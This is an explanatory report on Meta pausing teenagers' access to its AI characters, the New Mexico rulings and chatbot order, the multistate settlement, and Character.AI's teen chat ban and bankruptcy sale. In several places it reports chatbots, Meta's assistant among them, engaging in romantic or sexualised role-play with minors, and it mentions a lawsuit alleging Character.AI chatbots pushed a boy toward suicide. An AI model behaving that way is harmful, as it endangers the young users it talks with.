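By January 2026 Meta had narrowed the selection of characters open to teenagers, retrained its chatbots and promised parents a way to turn the characters off, but it had not hinted that it would remove them altogether. It announced the pause on Friday 23 January. A trial over harm to young people was due to start in Los Angeles the following week, and another was due to start in Santa Fe, New Mexico, ten days after the announcement. Many of the first news stories mentioned one trial or the other, and some writers concluded that the trials had prompted the pause.

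### Two trials

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Meta objects to handing over chatbot records in the New Mexico case |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta promises parental controls for early 2026 |
| 7 November 2025 | New Mexico wins access to chatbot records |
| 12 January 2026 | Judge Biedscheid rejects Meta's requests to dismiss the New Mexico case |
| 21 January 2026 | Wired reports that Meta wants chatbots kept out of the trial |
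| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces the pause |
| 26 January 2026 | Internal emails about the chatbots become public |
| 2 February 2026 | The New Mexico jury trial begins |
| 9 February 2026 | Opening statements in Santa Fe and Los Angeles |

Sources give two starting dates for the New Mexico trial. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court counts it from Monday 2 February, when jury selection was due to begin, according to the Albuquerque Journal. *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026), a listing by Courtroom View Network, which films trials, gives 9 February. Newsday reported that opening statements in the California case began the same day.

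The Associated Press linked the pause to a trial in Los Angeles, noting that Meta, TikTok and YouTube were due in court there a week later. AJC, an Atlanta news site, carried the story the same day. TikTok later settled, as did Snap, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). AP didn't explain why it chose this trial, but the Los Angeles case was the next one scheduled and the better known of the two, with several large companies as defendants.

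The New Mexico case is more relevant than the California ones, which didn't formally include chatbots. The California cases concerned features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and Axios told readers not to expect chatbot evidence in them (*AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits*, 2025). Swift and Hughes (2026) reported in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials* that the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, also strictly separated the design of the apps from the content on them. Section 230 is the federal law that largely protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

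The Los Angeles case could still have influenced Meta indirectly. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Axios that jurors would understand that "these companies are hurting kids" through AI, whatever the formal scope of the case. If Meta's lawyers thought the same, they had a reason to want the characters out of the news before either jury sat.

### The fight over chatbot evidence

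New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023, about ten weeks after the company launched its first AI characters. The complaint concerned sexual predators on Facebook and Instagram and designs that the state considered addictive. Chatbots entered the case later, partly because New Mexico was still collecting documents from Meta when Reuters published the company's internal chatbot rules in August 2025. The equivalent stage in California had already ended, as Axios (2025) pointed out.

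The state then complained to the judge that Meta was refusing to hand over all its chatbot records. It also complained that Meta would not agree to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on young people's safety, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta replied on 10 October that chatbots were irrelevant to the case and called the request "entirely infeasible" with two months left for gathering evidence and four until trial.

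A week later Mosseri and Wang promised parents new controls over the same chatbots. The promise was consistent with Meta's argument over the records, since a product can need better safeguards without belonging in a lawsuit that began before most people had used it. But Meta lost that argument on 7 November, although it wasn't yet clear which records it would have to produce.

Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026) reported that in January Meta tried to keep a long list of subjects from the jury, including chatbots. Forristal's TechCrunch article, *Meta seeks to limit evidence in child safety case* (2026), summarised other items on the list, including research on social media and young people's mental health, stories of teenage suicides, Meta's finances and its past privacy violations.

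Before a trial, companies often ask the court to exclude certain subjects. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Wired that some of Meta's requests were standard, such as leaving out its wealth, but that others were "quite aggressive", including the one about chatbots. He added that an outsider couldn't easily tell whether Meta had a specific reason for asking. Lemley is knowledgeable but hardly neutral, since he once defended Meta in a copyright case and then dropped the company as a client in disgust.

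Biedscheid's exact ruling on chatbots is unclear. He doesn't seem to have banned chatbot evidence completely, because the state's expert Damon McCoy cited Meta's internal chatbot tests during the jury phase. But the jury may have been out of the room at the time, as it sometimes is when lawyers argue over evidence. Courtroom View Network filmed only what happened in front of the jurors, so its recordings of McCoy's testimony on 12 and 13 February could show whether they heard about the tests.

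Meta's other requests had mixed results. Biedscheid largely kept evidence of statewide harm from the jury, saving it for a second phase in May that he heard alone. But in late February a child psychiatrist, Kimothi Cain, testified about rising numbers of young people who harmed themselves or attempted suicide, which was close to what Meta had wanted to exclude.

### What the emails contained

A filing by the state made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public on Monday 26 January, three days after the company announced the pause, so news coverage of them can't have caused the pause. Meta already knew what they contained because it had handed them over. It is not known whether its lawyers knew that the state was about to publish them.

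The messages date from early 2024, when Meta was preparing companion chatbots. That January, according to Reuters, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that a product which "creates U18 romantic AI's for adults" was neither advisable nor defensible. "U18" meant under 18, and Sinha was objecting to chatbots that would play minors in romances with adult users. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such chatbots because they sexualise minors.

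Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, was more worried about teenagers as users. He feared that they might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

None of the published messages is by Zuckerberg, so everything about his role comes from staff describing his views:

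- In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name was redacted relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to stop the companions from having explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. He also wanted to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance.
- A summary of a meeting on 20 February recorded that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to stress choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.
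- In March, one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

The first two accounts are compatible. Zuckerberg could have wanted looser rules for adults and a ban on explicit chats for younger teenagers. Such a ban would not have covered non-explicit romance, and might not have covered older teenagers. In the March exchange, staff also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

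The March message is the most damaging one for the history of the pause, because Meta promised parental controls in October 2025 and still hadn't delivered them for its AI characters when it paused teenagers' access. It's also the weakest evidence about Zuckerberg. An employee was repeating what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision, and those managers may have simplified it or used his name to end an argument.

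Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He argued that even these documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from making underage characters for romance. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it doesn't answer the claim about parental controls. Neither does the statement Meta sent to Engadget the next day. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a representative who said parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, which is much less control than being able to switch the chatbots off.

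Some outlets did not make these distinctions. Finviz, a financial site, wrote that Zuckerberg had allegedly "overruled internal safety warnings". It also described the whole lawsuit as about sexualised content from chatbot companions, though that issue was only a late and disputed addition to the case.

### Why January

Meta attributed the pause to its rebuild of the AI characters, which began after the October announcement, according to Sophie Vogel's statement in the Verge article that Ammon News reposted. Not wanting to build the parental controls twice is an ordinary engineering reason and explains well why they were late, but it doesn't explain why teenagers had to lose the old characters in the meantime while adults kept them.

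Meta's October promise to give parents an off switch early in 2026 may explain the pause. Once Meta decided not to build the switch for the existing characters, it could either leave teenagers using them without it or take the characters away. Meta's representative came close to this argument in the statement to Engadget, which described the pause as a way of "delivering on our promise of parental controls". The promise would also explain why Meta acted in January, because "early next year" was arriving and the company had to tell parents something.

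There was still no sign of the new characters for teenagers in early October, more than eight months after the pause, when Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app. This is the strongest evidence so far that the rebuild was a pretext, but it is only moderate evidence, because companies do abandon projects they meant to finish. Records showing that Meta decided on the pause before it started the rebuild would be much stronger.

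The argument that Meta was preparing for trial also rests on more than the dates. Meta had been trying since October to keep chatbots out of the New Mexico case, and it knew how its own staff had discussed them. The state was asking for changes to Meta's apps as well as penalties. If teenagers could no longer use the characters, a judge would have fewer changes to order, and any Meta witness asked about the characters could point out that teenagers were losing access to them.

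But the pause couldn't change what Meta had done in 2024 and 2025. It also put the chatbots back in the headlines ten days before the trial began, just when Meta was asking the judge to stop the jury hearing about them. A lawyer who cared only about the trial might well have advised waiting until it was over. An email in which Meta's lawyers proposed the pause would support the idea that the trial prompted it. A product schedule that already set a January cut-off before the autumn's court fight would be strong evidence against that idea.

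Regulators and legislators were pressing Meta too. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about the negative effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, and Engadget noted that the Texas attorney general was also investigating. A group of senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. California had passed a law requiring chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break. By withdrawing the characters, Meta could respond to all of this at once and weaken the case for a legal ban.

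However, none of these measures required Meta to remove anything. Much of the pressure also came before the October plan, including the Senate investigation, the letter from 44 attorneys general and Senator Markey's request that Meta end minors' access. At that point, Meta thought a switch for parents was enough. If regulators caused the pause, something they did between October and January must have changed Meta's mind. A private warning from the FTC could explain the change, but there is no public evidence of one.

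Meta may also have been following Character.AI, which had announced its own ban on teenagers in the autumn. Character.AI depends on its characters far more than Meta does, so its decision made it harder for Meta to argue that keeping teenagers was worth the risk. AP's story mentioned the ban, along with a lawsuit by a mother who says that Character.AI's chatbots pushed her son to kill himself. But Meta's notice doesn't mention any competitor, and Meta called its own measure temporary. Evidence that Meta discussed the ban internally in the weeks after the announcement would make this explanation much more convincing.

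These explanations are compatible. The rebuild probably accounts for the missing controls, and the October promise probably explains why Meta treated teenagers differently from adults. The trials and the investigations would have made it riskier to let teenagers keep using the old characters without controls, and someone at Meta very likely considered that. But this is an inference from how companies behave, and no public document shows who decided on the pause, when, or why.

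The dates alone prove little about why Meta acted, because almost anything it announced about teenagers that winter would have fallen within a few weeks of a hearing, a trial or an inquiry. A suspicious reader could also link its October post on parental controls to the lawsuit, since the post appeared a week after the filing about chatbot records and three weeks before the hearing on them.

### "Pause" or "abruptly halts"

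Most outlets chose fairly neutral verbs. Fox Business wrote that Meta would "suspend" access amid a "safety overhaul", and Engadget described the company as "temporarily pulling" access. Reuters used a blunter verb in its headline, *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026), but explained in the first sentence that Meta was building an updated version.

The most suspicious wording came from Oreskovic (2026), whose Fortune newsletter item, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, said Meta had "disclosed quietly on Friday" a move that came days before the New Mexico trial. The title's "abruptly" fits the announcement, which contradicted a plan only three months old, but not the cut-off, since teenagers would keep the characters until some point in the coming weeks. Reuters made a similar mistake a few days later when it reported that Meta had said it "removed"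 teenagers' access.

MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* opened with the New Mexico trial, before describing what Meta was doing. YPulse, a market research firm that studies young people, went furthest and wrote that the timing "isn't coincidental". Its only evidence was the date, and it described the New Mexico case as one about social media addiction, which was at best half of the case. It also said the pause would last until Meta "figures out how to make them safer", although Meta had promised only a "better experience" and had never conceded that the existing characters were unsafe.

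Reporters also disagreed about what Meta was building. Vogel described new characters for everyone, Reuters described an updated version for teenagers, and Diallo, citing TechCrunch, described "a special version" for them. Meta's explanation is more believable if it was rebuilding the whole product, because it would then have had a reason not to build parental controls twice. A special version for teenagers could have been the October plan running late.

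Early coverage largely left out child-safety groups, and AP, Engadget, The Verge and Fortune quoted none of them. Readers mostly got Meta's explanation and a reminder of the lawsuits. The groups' earlier demands suggest the pause would have only partly satisfied them. Common Sense Media had wanted under-18s kept off Meta AI entirely, but Meta still let teenagers use the assistant.

Critics who see the pause as a quiet retreat can point to how Meta announced it. Meta put the notice at the top of an old article on a Friday, when companies are often suspected of burying bad news. The layout confused even journalists. The Verge, like Engadget, had to correct its story the same day. The Verge's correction made clear that Meta was still working on the insights for parents.

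But Meta also made sure that the press knew. The notice carries a time of 9 a.m. Pacific, noon in New York, which is early for a company trying to avoid coverage. Bloomberg's item appeared fourteen minutes later and already summarised a TechCrunch report, including details about the new characters that aren't in the notice, so TechCrunch had almost certainly spoken to Meta beforehand. TechCrunch was also an odd choice if Meta wanted to keep attention off the New Mexico trial, because it had covered Meta's attempt to limit the trial evidence only the day before. Vogel then answered The Verge's questions, and a spokesperson confirmed to Engadget that the new characters would come with parental controls.

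"Quiet" fits the notice better than it fits Meta's handling of the press. Journalists had the story within minutes, while a parent who doesn't follow technology news would have had to reopen a three-month-old post to find it. "Retreat" is fairer, because Meta had defended its AI characters in October as suitable for teenagers with some extra controls, and then withdrew teenagers' access to them.

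## What the courts and the states later required of Meta

Meta voluntarily paused teenagers' access to the characters before any court had ruled against it. Two months later, a jury in Santa Fe found the company liable for misleading the public about children's safety. In August, Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors in New Mexico. Almost all the other states settled with Meta that month, mostly over the design of Facebook and Instagram.

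### The two New Mexico claims

New Mexico's first claim was that Meta had deceived consumers in violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that Meta presented its apps as safe for children despite repeated warnings from its employees and outside experts.

The second claim was public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to fish in a river or breathe reasonably clean air. This claim did not depend on what Meta had told anyone. A court can order whoever is responsible for a public nuisance to end the interference and repair the damage.

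The jury decided only the deception claim. It found against Meta on 24 March 2026, after deliberating for one day according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had wanted far more. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reports that one of the state's calculations, which assumed that 21% of teenage users had been harmed, came to $1.3 billion. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff objected that the state had called no expert on damages.

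The number of violations depended on how many young people the deception had affected. Biedscheid told the jurors to work out how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the apps because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would not have used them if they had been.

In September, another New Mexico jury counted violations very differently in a separate case about Facebook's privacy promises and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people who might have seen them, for a total of more than 43 million violations. Judge Francis Mathew then set the penalty at $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). The case did not concern chatbots or teenagers, but the state, the defendant and the statute were the same. Legal experts quoted in *Meta has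 strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) thought Meta could challenge the judgment because nobody had to prove that a particular person saw the statements. Meta would find it harder to challenge the $375 million on the same grounds, because the jurors in that case had to connect each violation with young people's use of the apps.

Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury in May. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to clean up its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, called the theory the first of its kind.

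The evidence of harm came from schools, doctors, police and statisticians. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought Meta's experts had looked at too little of the evidence. He accepted that poverty, violence and other companies' apps also contributed, but harm can have more than one cause.

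On 6 August Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for repairing the damage, including $420 million for treatment. New Mexico had asked for $953 million in June (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). The state's expert wanted a fifteen-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics and reduced the sum to reflect Meta's share of the market.

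Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes New Mexico $942 million. Fortune (2026) put Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so the total is less than six days of profit.

The day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her a total of $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%.

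### How much the courts heard about chatbots

Chatbots were a small part of the New Mexico case. The only chatbot testimony Biedscheid cites in his judgment is Brian Levine's, from 7 May, more than six weeks after the jury had finished. The cited passage fills about eight pages of a trial transcript that runs past page 21,600. The jury may have heard something about Meta's chatbot tests in February, but nothing in the judgment suggests that the jury's $375 million penalty was for what chatbots said to teenagers. None of the $567 million is specifically for harm from chatbots.

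Biedscheid made one factual finding about Meta's chatbots, that users interact with them in a sexualised way. It is in paragraph 33, at the end of a passage about Instagram recommending children's accounts to predators, and is based only on Levine's testimony.

That finding is thin because it doesn't estimate how many New Mexico teenagers had such conversations or separate the AI characters from the Meta AI assistant. The judgment never mentions the pause, although Meta had probably cut off teenagers' access to the characters by the time Levine testified. This could matter on appeal because, by Biedscheid's account of the law, he could order remedies only for harm that was ongoing or highly probable. Teenagers' continued access to the assistant is the better justification for an order about minors.

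### The chatbot order, and how it differs from the pause

In his brief reasons for the order, Biedscheid points out an inconsistency in Meta's defence. Meta had stressed how often adolescents get around its safety tools, but it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using chatbots as instructed. He concludes that Meta should have expected users, including adolescents, to misuse chatbots out of malice or mischief and to hurt themselves or others.

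This answers Meta's objection in 2025 that The Wall Street Journal's test conversations were manufactured and hypothetical. If misuse is foreseeable, a company can't excuse a bad reply by showing that the user was trying to get one.

Under the order in paragraph 159, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. This second requirement would cover the under-age characters that Meta's safety staff had objected to in 2024.

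| | The pause | The New Mexico chatbot order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Meta | Judge Biedscheid |
| What teenagers can't do | Chat with AI characters about anything | Have romantic or sexualised chats with any chatbot the order covers |
| Meta AI assistant | Not affected | Still available, but covered |
| Adults | Not affected | No romance or sex involving minors, even simulated |
| Where | Worldwide, as announced | New Mexico |
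| How long | Until the new characters are ready | Five years |
| If Meta fails | No formal consequence | The state can ask the court for penalties or further orders |

Unlike the pause, the order also covers Meta's AI assistant, which had taken part in sexual role-play in the 2025 tests. But it restricts the characters much less, because Meta could immediately give New Mexico's teenagers access to all of them again as long as none flirted. The order would still allow a character to keep a lonely fourteen-year-old talking until midnight if the conversation wasn't romantic.

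Another paragraph of the judgment might make it harder for Meta to bring the characters back. Biedscheid noted that Meta had improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, and he ruled that it may not discontinue or weaken "any minimum standards of protection" without the state's written agreement or a court order. It is not obvious whether this rule covers the pause. New Mexico could argue that it does, because Meta announced the pause during the lawsuit, and that Meta needs permission to end it in the state. Meta could answer that the paragraph belongs to a part of the judgment about sexual exploitation and Teen Accounts, and that it had always called the pause temporary.

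It is also unclear which chatbots the order covers. Paragraph 159 refers simply to Meta's AI chatbots, which would include the assistant wherever it appears. Earlier, however, Biedscheid limited all his orders to Facebook and Instagram and excluded WhatsApp, because WhatsApp doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers. That reasoning makes sense for predators who find children through recommendations, but less sense for the assistant, which a teenager can open in WhatsApp without anyone recommending it. The judgment doesn't deal separately with the assistant in Messenger, in the Meta AI app or in smart glasses.

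The wording is strict in other respects. Biedscheid's rule on overnight notifications refers to accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to minors, but his chatbot rule refers only to "users under the age of 18". Under a literal reading, Meta would break the order if the assistant flirted with a sixteen-year-old whom the company had taken for an adult. He also set no permitted failure rate, though every company's chatbot sometimes fails. A court would presumably not punish Meta for a single bad reply among millions, but the order doesn't specify how many would justify a penalty.

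The order's restrictions on adults may be too broad. Barring adults from simulating romance with a child is easy to defend, but the order also bars them from discussing it. Read literally, that could stop a survivor of abuse from asking the assistant how to report it, or a student from asking about the romance in *Romeo and Juliet*, because Juliet is thirteen. Meta's revised 2025 guidelines had avoided this problem by letting chatbots discuss abuse without enabling or encouraging it, but the order has no such exception.

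### Free speech and Section 230

Meta argued that Section 230, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, protected it from the nuisance claim altogether.

Biedscheid rejected the defence because New Mexico had sued over Meta's design choices, not over what users posted. He had no binding precedent, so he relied on cases from elsewhere. In one 2021 case, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and a reward system that encouraged dangerous behaviour. The harm in that case came from something Snapchat had built, and the company could have prevented it without removing anyone's posts.

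Section 230 also affected Biedscheid's choice of remedies, as did the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms encourage compulsive use, but he did not restrict them. They determine how people see other users' posts, so restricting them might break federal law. Rival apps have them too, and he feared that restricting only Meta would damage it unfairly.

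He was more willing to change features that had little to do with content. Meta must hide like counts from under-18s by default, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and limit each teenager to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. It must also show teenagers a weekly banner with links to safety information. Most of these requirements replace stronger measures that he thought he couldn't order.

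The chatbot order differs because it directly restricts what a product and its users may say to each other, yet Biedscheid did not separately explain why it is compatible with the First Amendment or Section 230. Section 230 seems the smaller problem. Meta's own software produces the assistant's replies, so they are hard to call another person's information, although this is less clear for a character whose instructions a member of the public wrote. The First Amendment could be a bigger problem, particularly for the ban on adults' discussions. A higher court could narrow that part and keep the protection for minors.

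Meta may not want to fight hard against the protection for minors, because its own rules had barred romantic role-play with them since 2025. Meta could change those rules at any time, but the order made the ban a legal duty, at least in one state.

### Why the judge refused a monitor

New Mexico wanted an independent child safety monitor to check that Meta obeyed. Biedscheid found the proposal vague. He contrasted it with a factory's monitor, which measures whether known pollutants are within a set limit. In his analogy, the state's monitor would also choose the pollutants, set the limits and decide whether the factory should make something else.

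Before the May hearings, the judge had warned both sides that he was "probably not the easiest sell" on becoming a "one-person legislature" who also acted as judge and enforcer, News From The States reported.

Meta must file reports on its own progress with the court twice a year. The state can have any agency or outside body check Meta's compliance, and can return to court if Meta falls short. Biedscheid kept the option of appointing a monitor for a single requirement if it keeps causing disputes.

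That works well enough for notifications, since anyone with a teenager's phone can see whether they arrive at 2 a.m. Chatbots are harder to check because their failures tend to appear deep in long private conversations, and the same prompt can produce good and bad replies at different times. The order doesn't require Meta to test its chatbots in any particular way or to publish the results. New Mexico would have to run its own tests, repeatedly and with a large number of conversations, to show that Meta was failing to "prevent" anything. The chatbot requirement may be the part of the judgment that most needed a monitor.

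### The settlement with the other states

The other states' case went to trial on 18 August in a federal court in California and lasted eight days before Meta settled. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The main changes for users under 18 are:

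- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which again only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours, by default
- no visible like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised.

If other social media platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. In its announcement, Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to accept them. The settlement also includes the age checks covered earlier and an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) gives the auditor's term as five years.

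News reports disagree about how many states settled and for how much. California's list has 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The three missing states are New Mexico, Florida and Texas. Adding Texas, which made a separate agreement with Meta, gives the totals of 48 states and 52 attorneys general found in some other reports. The separate agreement is probably also why some reports put the money at $18 billion and others at $17 billion. Some reports mix the two sets of figures. Gioino gives 51 attorneys general and $18 billion, while Searchlight New Mexico gives 52 and $17 billion.

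Critics disagreed about whether the settlement did too little or too much. Fairplay told Gioino it was disappointed that Meta could leave its recommendation algorithms on by default. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried about privacy and about limiting what all young people can see regardless of their individual needs. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, thought campaigners would always ask for more and that the changes were at least steps in the right direction.

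### Whether the settlement lacks a chatbot ban

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, welcomed the settlement but told Gioino he had hoped it would be as strong as what his state had won, "including a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". His office repeated the point to Searchlight New Mexico.

He appears to be right about the ban. California's summary of the terms is detailed enough to mention make-over filters, but it doesn't mention chatbots. This is probably because the states sued in 2023 over compulsive use of Instagram and Facebook, when Meta's characters had barely launched. Texas negotiated its own terms, so any promise about chatbots in that agreement would not help teenagers in other states.

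The 51 attorneys general still have two possible ways to challenge Meta over its chatbots under their settlement. Meta promised to keep teenagers in the 13+ content setting and to maintain and improve its existing content protections for teenagers. It also applies the 13+ setting to its AI's replies, and if the promise extends to the AI, a state could complain about an assistant that flirts with thirteen-year-olds. The settlement also forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features, which might cover a false claim that the assistant refuses romance with teenagers. Both arguments are less direct than New Mexico's, and a state would first have to establish that the settlement covers these cases.

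Torrez's broader claim that New Mexico got the stronger terms is only partly true.

| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic chatbot conversations with minors | Banned | No direct ban announced |
| Time limit for teenagers | 90 hours a month, compulsory | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Recommendation algorithms | No change | Option of a non-personalised feed |
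| Outside oversight | No monitor | Independent auditor |

New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents. California, with around 39 million people, expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, or roughly $38 to $54 each. If the judgment stands, these figures support the claim by Torrez's office that the state recovered over eight times as much per person as it would have by joining the other states.

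Steven Perfrement, a lawyer for the state, told legislators that New Mexico would probably get the settlement's other protections too, because Meta would find it difficult to switch them off for one small state. He may be right about some of them. By the same reasoning, New Mexico's chatbot ban might spread to other states, although Education Week (2026) reported that Biedscheid's measures apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta has no deadline for introducing them.

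### The appeal, the settlement's approval and a chatbot law

As soon as Biedscheid ruled, Meta promised to appeal. It said it works hard to keep people safe on its platforms, according to Fortune. In April, between the two phases of the trial, the company had threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico, Gioino reports.

Appeals in such cases are normally due within 30 days, which here meant early September. Meta had not appealed by 26 August, but it had asked Biedscheid to let it post a bond of $1.8 billion, nearly twice what it owed, to stop New Mexico from collecting the money in the meantime. Torrez expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM, and planned to ask for payment while it went on.

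It isn't clear whether Biedscheid accepted the bond or suspended any of his orders. His judgment pauses the five-year period during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, so Meta can't use up the period in court. But this provision leaves unclear whether Meta must obey the chatbot order during the appeal. There is no public evidence yet that the order has changed how Meta's chatbots behave in New Mexico.

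The multistate settlement needed a federal judge's approval, and it is unclear when the court gave it. The settlement's start date appears to be the day after the announcement, which could mean that the judge signed it very quickly or only that the parties chose that date.

Torrez also wants new legislation. KANW (2026) reported that the day after Biedscheid's ruling, he praised it as historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do for children online. According to Gioino, he was already drafting a state bill in August to extend child-safety protections to AI chatbots. A law could apply to every company's chatbots, whereas Biedscheid's order binds only Meta and expires after five years.

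The bill seems to have made little progress. Later that month, his department recommended that legislators pass a general social media safety law with compulsory age verification and an overhaul of consumer protection, but its recommendations did not mention chatbots. When legislators asked what the social media law should contain, Perfrement said this was "above my pay grade; I just sue people." The chatbot bill was still only a proposal in early December, and New Mexico's legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027.

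## How other companies and lawmakers restricted companion chatbots for minors

Character.AI, the best-known alternative to Meta's AI characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s two months before Meta announced its pause. OpenAI still let teenagers use its chatbot but changed how it responds to them. Lawmakers debated whether to bar minors from companion chatbots or regulate how the chatbots interact with them.

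### Character.AI gives up its main product for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chat, in which users can talk with a character about almost anything for as long as they like. Fortune reported that teenagers would first get two hours of chat a day, and that the company would keep lowering this limit until the ban took full effect by 25 November. The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November and then moved to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

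Teenagers kept their accounts. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, they could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, among other things. The main replacement was Stories, a visual feature in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Stories can also be absorbing, but it gives teenagers much less room to confide in a character about their own lives.

Character.AI conceded more than Meta has when it explained its restrictions. It said regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Better filters would not prevent any harm caused by the chatting itself. Meta has promised to bring its characters back with parental controls, which makes sense only if the problem is what the characters say or how little parents know.

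The decision was also a bigger loss for Character.AI than the pause was for Meta. SiliconANGLE put the number of affected users at about two million, or 10% of Character.AI's 20 million, and conversation was the main thing the company offered them.

Like Meta, Character.AI had to identify users under 18. It first estimated age from the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. This method could miss some of the teenagers most at risk, because a fifteen-year-old who prefers romantic characters written for adults might look older. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes a fuller system that combines the company's own tools with outside ones.

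Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised doubts from the first day. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. But its guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so the warning may predate the new checks.

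### What happened to the teenagers' old chats

EMARKETER noted that Character.AI still let teenagers read their earlier conversations after the ban. This was considerate towards users who had grown attached to a character, but it also meant that the company kept the conversations.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if the company could not find a suitable buyer. It did not say how much losing its teenage users had contributed.

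The sale was to include users' chats. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court in November to stop it. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some of the chats were sexual, and in others users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The states objected that neither Character.AI's privacy promises nor users' deletion requests would bind the new owner.

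The states seem to have got what they wanted on minors. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the app with an offer of over $32 million and will keep running it. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that no accounts of under-18s, or data associated with them, will go to the buyer. Existing teenage users will probably lose what was left of the service when the sale closes, which the company expects around 31 December. The announcement leaves open whether anyone will delete the accounts and whether the new owner will let teenagers sign up again. The court still had to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

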